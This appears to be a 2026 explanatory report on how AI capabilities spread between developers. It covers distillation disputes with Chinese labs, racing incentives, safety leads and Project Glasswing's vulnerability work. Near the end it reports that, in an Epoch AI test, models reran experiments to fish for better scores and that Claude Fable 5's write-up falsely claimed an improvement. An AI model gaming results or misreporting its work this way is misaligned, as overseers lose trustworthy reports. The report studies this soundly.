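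Investors may have worried about losing the two men's future work rather than about what they would tell their new colleagues. Jumper had worked mainly on proteins, so he probably couldn't tell Anthropic much about how Google trains Gemini. Some people carry knowledge in both directions. Barret Zoph, an OpenAI vice president who worked on post-training, left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and had left again by June.

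Nobody has measured how much these staff moves speed up a rival. Meta hired heavily in 2025 and had plenty of chips, but it was still about four months behind OpenAI in April 2026.

Pay tends to draw people towards the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers leave for companies with less compute, as when OpenAI staff join France's Mistral, but others move from universities to the companies with the most compute.

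### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a large "teacher" model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher gives token i a probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Companies use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival usually sees only a closed model's text, so it trains the student to give a high probability to each token the teacher produced. People also call this distillation, although the student gets less information from each answer.

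The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. A student that learns from graded attempts isn't limited to imitating the teacher. Lambert points out that students can sometimes outperform their teachers.

Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). "Active parameters" are the ones a model uses for each token.

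| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model retained much less of R1's capability than its MATH score alone suggests, as the other two columns show. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but only several-fold for science questions.

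Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the training needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation explains only part of that reduction.

A company that wants to distil a rival's model still needs a good pretrained model of its own. To make that model reason well in many different settings, the company also needs practice environments and its own reinforcement learning. It can't query a model that the leader keeps internal. The distilled model may also do well on benchmarks but know less about everything else.

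### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was trying to obtain, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, and answers to political questions that would satisfy censors |
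| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the three companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The average account had only about 700 exchanges, so Anthropic looked for similar prompts coming from many accounts. It linked the traffic to the companies through IP addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

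MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to that model. A rival can therefore begin distilling a model almost as soon as the rival gains access to it, although training takes longer.

If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot each collected far more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. But MiniMax collected almost four times as much as Moonshot, which has the stronger models, so the amount of Claude data doesn't determine how good a model is. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and the companies may have collected data from other models too. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress earlier that month.

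None of the three companies had publicly answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed covered it. The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no evidence behind them and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it didn't name any. It also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against copying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

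The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Kahn notes that US export controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable for all users during part of that time. Moonshot can't have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Fable's answers in 37 days, though it could have used them in the last stages of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

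The US government considers distillation central to Chinese progress. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three that Anthropic had named. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

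Lambert thinks distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and gives more credit to Moonshot's research and skill. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, considers the concerns largely overblown, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In interviews for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and Kimi K3's technical innovations.

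Anthropic's position falls between these views. In July, it argued that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in the outcome.

The independent researcher Gavin Leech roughly estimated how much different causes had contributed to Kimi K3. The essay *America First* cites his estimate as a reason to think that slowing American models would probably slow Chinese ones too. Its author doesn't know how confident Leech is in the estimate and calls the whole argument speculative. The essay also credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies now rely on, and proposes measuring how much each new foreign model owes to American ones.

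A model's behaviour offers only weak clues about whether it was trained on a rival's outputs. Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, but it could have learned that from Claude's answers on public websites. Some analysts compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

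Anthropic's records are good evidence that distillation took place on a large scale, but they can't show how much it improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

### Theft of secrets and weights

Theft, unlike distillation, could transfer a model that its developer has never released. The weights of a model the size of GLM-5 would take just over three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

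No rival is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, although a theft could have gone undetected. There is better evidence of trade secret theft. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives take American AI technology through espionage and economic theft, as well as distillation.

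### Shared suppliers

When Nvidia releases a faster chip, several of its customers can improve their models at about the same time without learning anything from one another. Google and Amazon also make chips that other American developers use. Even direct rivals supply each other, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best of these chips, but some get access anyway. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It also reports that prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

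Developers can also buy training data and practice tasks from the same supplier, which might use what it learned from one customer in its work for another. There is little public evidence of how often this happens. Lambert describes Anthropic's data budgets as reaching a billion dollars, while China's data industry is only beginning to grow. Distillation can partly replace these suppliers. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic described it as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines.

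### What rivals can't easily copy

A developer that knows how to train a model still needs the compute to do it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Just Security puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74%. Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the processing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will total about 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

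DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. Lawfare reports that this significantly delayed the model. It also cites a Chinese technology blogger who said V4 couldn't handle images because of shortages of compute and cash. DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's trouble also shows how much know-how depends on particular machines, since a skilled team couldn't simply move a method that worked on one company's chips to another's. A large training run depends on engineers, data specialists and researchers who each know part of the process, so no single employee can take all of it to a rival. Access to compute also shapes researchers' experience. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert suggested that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand high-end chips to work with.

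Serving millions of customers takes still more compute. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Z.ai had asked for help with a shortage of computing power in February. One commentator quoted by The Decoder argues that a small, talented laboratory can greatly reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model but still be unable to afford to serve it. A company with fewer customers has more of its compute left for training, so a shortage may limit the number of people who use a model more than it limits the model's capability.

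### When catching up is possible

A new technique helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. This condition is central to Epoch AI's analysis. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower, and a new method makes each unit of compute three times as useful. If both adopt it, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but if only the follower can use it, that advantage falls to a factor of about 3.3.

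Inventing better methods probably doesn't favour the follower. The leader can run more experiments, and some improvements work better in larger models, although scarce compute encourages companies to look for efficient designs. Copying methods helps both sides, particularly when followers publish their work, as DeepSeek does. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries in which a 10% rise in related companies' research spending raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of AI capability, but a benefit of that size would be far too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

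Distillation is the most promising way for a follower to catch up, because the leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI expects it to narrow a tenfold compute gap by several times but not to close it. However, Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 with R1, using about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI treats the first reasoning models as an exception, because companies were still discovering how to train them and could make unusually large efficiency gains.

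In this analysis, published in April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Three months later, Lambert judged that Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. This suggests that followers can make better use of limited compute than the forecast implied, though one strong release doesn't refute a forecast about several years.

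### A model of the follower's progress

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines a follower's own work and what it learns from the leader in one equation. Each month, the follower advances by

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The number δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI systems. With constant research speeds, the calculation is simpler:

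next month's gap = (1 − δ) × this month's gap + leader's research − follower's research

Suppose δ is 0.2, the follower is 10 points behind, and both companies gain the same number of points each month from their own research. Only diffusion then changes the gap, removing a fifth of what remains each month. The gap falls to 8 points, then 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and, after five months, 3.3. It shrinks more slowly as the follower gets closer and has less to learn, and it never quite reaches zero.

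If the leader's research is faster, the gap moves towards a fixed size instead. It stops changing when the amount diffusion closes each month equals the leader's advantage in research:

eventual gap = (leader's research − follower's research) / δ

| Leader's research advantage, in points a month | Gap after five months | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
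| 3 | 13.4 | 15 |

The follower can therefore learn from the leader every month and still fall further behind. A persistent gap isn't evidence that diffusion has stopped.

The lag in months is the eventual gap divided by the leader's speed. If the follower did no research of its own, the lag would be 1/δ, or five months when δ is 0.2. Any research by the follower shortens it. If the seven-month average lag of Chinese models was stable, δ can't have been higher than 1/7, or about 14% a month. This limit is rough because the measured gap varied widely.

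Gan uses a δ of 0.106, based on a scenario in which a follower starts six months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped completely. In this scenario, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. That percentage follows from the assumptions and doesn't measure what Chinese companies learn from American ones.

The equation also leaves out some of what happens in practice. It includes no flow from the follower to the leader, although American companies build on Chinese models and may use Chinese methods. It assumes that a bigger gap always makes diffusion faster, but a company with too little compute may be unable to use much of what it learns. It also keeps δ the same whatever the leader does, although the leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it internal, or let them close the gap in a day by publishing the weights.

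## Whether a short lead makes racing more or less attractive

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI complain more about a race than staff at other developers, even though the two companies are often only weeks apart. If rivals can match any advance within weeks, being first should be worth very little, which seems to undermine the claim that competition makes developers hurry.

### Smaller prizes and costlier delays

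The argument that short leads weaken the race runs as follows:

1. A new capability earns its developer extra money only while rivals lack it.
2. Rivals match it within weeks.
3. Following costs much less than leading.
4. A company therefore does better to let somebody else go first.

Catching up with the frontier may take fewer resources than advancing it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that each further gain at the frontier takes more compute and data than the last, while a follower can save effort by distilling the leader's model. Anthropic complains that distillation gives Chinese companies nearly the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

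But companies that follow cheaply rarely follow within weeks. Meta replicated GPT-3 cheaply but took 23 months. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking test in 23 days, so it must already have been training a similar model. A company that wants to stay within weeks of the leader has to spend roughly as much as the leader, so it saves little by not trying to win.

People who think short leads strengthen the race start from different premises:

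1. Some rewards go to whoever is ahead on the day, such as a large contract or a round of investment.
2. When leads last a few weeks, even a modest delay hands first place to a rival.
3. Developers therefore have no time to spare for extra safety work.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic, which he thought was winning in September, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters. A company in that position has a strong reason to lead this month, even if a rival will catch up the next.

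An example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose the best model earns its developer an extra $100 million a week until a rival matches it, and whoever releases first also wins a $1 billion contract. The leader is considering five more weeks of testing.

| | Rival four weeks behind | Rival a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for releasing now | $1.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
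| Reward after five more weeks of testing | $0 | $5.7 billion |
| Cost of the testing | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion |

Being first is worth less than a quarter as much when the rival is close behind as when it is far behind, but the same testing costs nearly three times as much. Short leads therefore give companies less reason to invest in getting ahead and more reason to release a finished model without delay. The second effect depends on the contract. Without it, having a close rival rather than a distant one would lower the cost of testing from $0.5 billion to $0.4 billion.

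The same two effects appear in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, or how much it minds losing. If faster diffusion halves the lead and changes nothing else, the safety level halves too. But a company that expects to catch up soon should also mind losing less. If enmity also halves, the safety level stays the same, so faster diffusion makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

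Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race between the US and China would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Those developers were months behind at the time, so a neck-and-neck race can't be the main reason they published so little.

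Some safety work takes so few resources that even a developer with a short lead could do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. If that meant 1–2% slower progress, a year's work would take four to seven days longer. A short lead is therefore a much better excuse for refusing to pause than for skipping these precautions.

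### Spending a lead on safety

Some people want the leading developer to race now so that it can be more cautious later. It would build a lead of many months, then give it up by slowing down when AI becomes dangerous enough to need the extra time.

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, China doesn't match the abilities of that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. But the American lead is still growing in that scenario, which would be unlikely if developers were using it to slow down. Anthropic presents the lead mainly as a way to gain influence over China and protect national security.

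Its chief executive has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He argues that today's models are capable enough to make that research productive, whereas a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would just cover the time Amodei wants, but the United States has never sustained a lead that long. Its lead averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are between three and six months.

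The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think even two years would be far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is close to that long, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, it would use the lead to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China.

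The two sides disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work with good models would solve most of the problem, a large lead could give a developer enough time to do it. If the work takes a decade, a 24-month lead is not much more useful than a six-month one.

Even a long enough lead could be difficult to use, because the leader has to notice the danger in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how easily a company could miss it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

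The lead also has to last until the company needs it. *Against racing to AGI* rates AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would reliably stop the best-resourced governments. A government that stole the leader's model weights could erase most of a two-year lead at once if it had the chips and skill to use them.

An American lead of six months over China doesn't give Anthropic six months to spare if OpenAI is three weeks behind it. Building a lead also brings the dangerous period closer for everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He maintains that it lets Anthropic pull its rivals towards safer practices, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

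A lead of a few weeks can still give a developer time for a short pause. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a significantly better new model to improve future ones. Lifland reports modelling of what such measures would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks |
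| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every model improvement | About 2 months |

The same modelling suggests that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that wants to use its lead well should therefore slow the research itself.

### Whether AI research could make leads last

All of this assumes that rivals keep catching up. They might stop catching up if the leader's AI systems became good enough to speed up its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, which produces better systems that find further improvements. A company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night. But the copies and their experiments all need compute, so a shortage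 of chips could limit the acceleration. Anthropic expects this to favour whoever has the most compute, and to turn an advantage in chips into a lasting lead in AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that the process has begun. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

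In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He cautions that the estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. He adds that progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

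Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy some of what is making it faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

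How a doubling of speed affects a company's lead depends on whether its rivals speed up too. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a follower that has been moving at the same pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, then after a year it is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower would need 15 months to catch up even if the leader stopped completely. If both double their speed, the gap remains three months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in six weeks. An acceleration that spreads to everyone therefore halves the time a leader could pause before being caught.

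Diffusion would limit the lead even in the first case. If the follower also closed 10.6% of the gap each month by learning from the leader, as in the scenario Gan uses, the gap would settle at about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in roughly six months. The leader could keep pulling away only if its research kept speeding up relative to its rival's.

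So far the acceleration seems to have spread. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry. In October 2026, a year after the start of the faster period METR measured, Mantell and Stewart ranked Anthropic's best public model level with OpenAI's and just ahead of Google's. Anthropic may be further ahead with its internal models, but a year of faster progress hadn't given it a lasting public lead.

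AI systems also remain poor at having new ideas that work, the part of research that would be hardest for a rival to match. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method, each with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

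On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that, the figure was 15%, which Sol seems to have reached by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although its write-up claimed it did. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

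GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer models that were probably trained on the paper, still failed to match its results. This is relevant to how capabilities spread as well as to invention. If a model can't reliably reproduce a method in its training data, a follower can't yet rely on its AI systems to copy the leader.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because METR measured how fast a company improves when thousands of skilled people work with AI, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's speed without having any original ideas. Epoch AI also tested only one invention, with models that were several months old, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)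 likewise found that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

Rivals would stop catching up quickly if one company's systems could do research on their own before its rivals' could, and if the company kept both the systems and their discoveries secret. Even a lead of a few weeks could then grow, and that possibility is the best reason for a company to race now. If several companies reached that point together, each would move faster and none would gain time to slow down.

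### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in a country's interest even if the country cares only about itself. They mean countries, above all the United States, that hope AGI will give them a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and make two changes.

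| What the two countries do | Payoffs assumed by supporters of racing | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the first version, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The first change lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and the loss of control over AI. The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance.

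The second change depends on the length of the lead. A country whose AI is 15 steps ahead might be able to dominate a rival, but being one step ahead might achieve very little. Theft can shorten a lead, and a frightened rival might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. A burst of very rapid AI-led research could create a longer lead, but it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

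One reply is that the rival may race anyway, in which case most of the danger would exist whatever the first country did, and holding back would let the rival win. Amodei argues similarly when he rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The revised payoffs only partly answer this reply. Racing now has no advantage over holding back if the rival holds back, but it still yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Even a small chance that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice, unless holding back changes what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it would, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too.

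It is possible to work out how much influence restraint would need. Let p be the chance that the rival races if the first country races, and q the chance if it holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better when

q < 2p/3

If the rival is 90% likely to race against a developer that races, restraint has to bring that likelihood below 60%, which is two-thirds of 90%. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold isn't an estimate, but restraint clearly has to influence the rival a good deal.

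Short leads make this condition easier to meet. Suppose rivals catch up so quickly that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner takes on the danger of hurrying and gains little. Holding back is then better whenever the rival is less than 50% likely to race, even if it doesn't influence the rival's choice. Losing to a rival would also do less harm, which is another reason to hold back.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke it to. If they are right, the reply is weak when applied to the two countries. It is much stronger when applied to American companies, which can already see their rivals spending enormous sums to stay ahead.

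Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race even when it is certain that a rival will, because a catastrophe such as human extinction could be far worse than the rival's victory. If joining the race made such a catastrophe likely enough, the country would do better to lose.

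## Controlling dangerous capabilities that others will soon have

A lead of a few months can be long enough to prepare for a particular danger, though it may be too short to solve alignment. For example, if the first developer to build a model that can break into computer networks doesn't release it publicly, software companies can fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model.

### The defenders' window

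Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why defenders usually get some time before dangerous capabilities spread. The companies that spend most on compute will tend to discover these capabilities first. Training then gets cheaper, and an image classifier with 93% accuracy that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. By the time smaller developers can reproduce a dangerous capability, defenders can use the leaders' newer models against attackers who have weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attacking could be so much easier than defending that a better model wouldn't help enough.

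The protection this interval gives depends on what defenders can finish within it. Suppose a developer discovers a capability in January and anyone can download it in August. If the developer needs a month to recognise the danger and warn people, engineers need four months to write a fix, and users take three more to install it, the defence is ready in September, a month too late. Delaying the spread by a month would solve the problem, as would cutting a month from the defenders' work.

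The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should focus on using it well, because they can't prevent the spread indefinitely. Governments can follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. Keeping terrorists from getting help with biological weapons is harder, because it requires controlling a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and inspections became more invasive but less effective.

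*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling the spread of capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Toner says the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts therefore lengthen the buffer, as do modest delays in making a capability widely available. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. Many of the defences she suggests don't require AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

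She doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several dangers could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also much less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test of this idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company believed the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting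 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October the company had merged Glasswing with another programme and created three tiers of access.

The window closed in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks | 3 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable but has extra safeguards | 9 |
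| Late July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, a partial match | 16 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 |

The developers of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 can watch for misuse and ban users, which Moonshot can't do with downloaded copies of its Kimi models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

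Defenders therefore had about 30 weeks before an open-weight model this capable became available, or 16 if Kimi K3's less reliable hacking was already dangerous enough. The 30-week estimate may be slightly too high, because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with the successor to Mythos Preview, and some open-weight model could have matched Mythos Preview itself earlier. However, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October.

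### How many flaws were fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but outsiders can't tell how many they have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly. The public figures cover only open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. It then reports the flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often small teams. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (2026).

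| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. He found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). KIberblick explains that the higher count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while the count of 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". The higher count is probably the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, maintainers had patched only one reported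 flaw in eight.

Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. Some will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, so the real backlog is smaller. But a patch doesn't protect anyone until users install it, and these figures don't show how many have.

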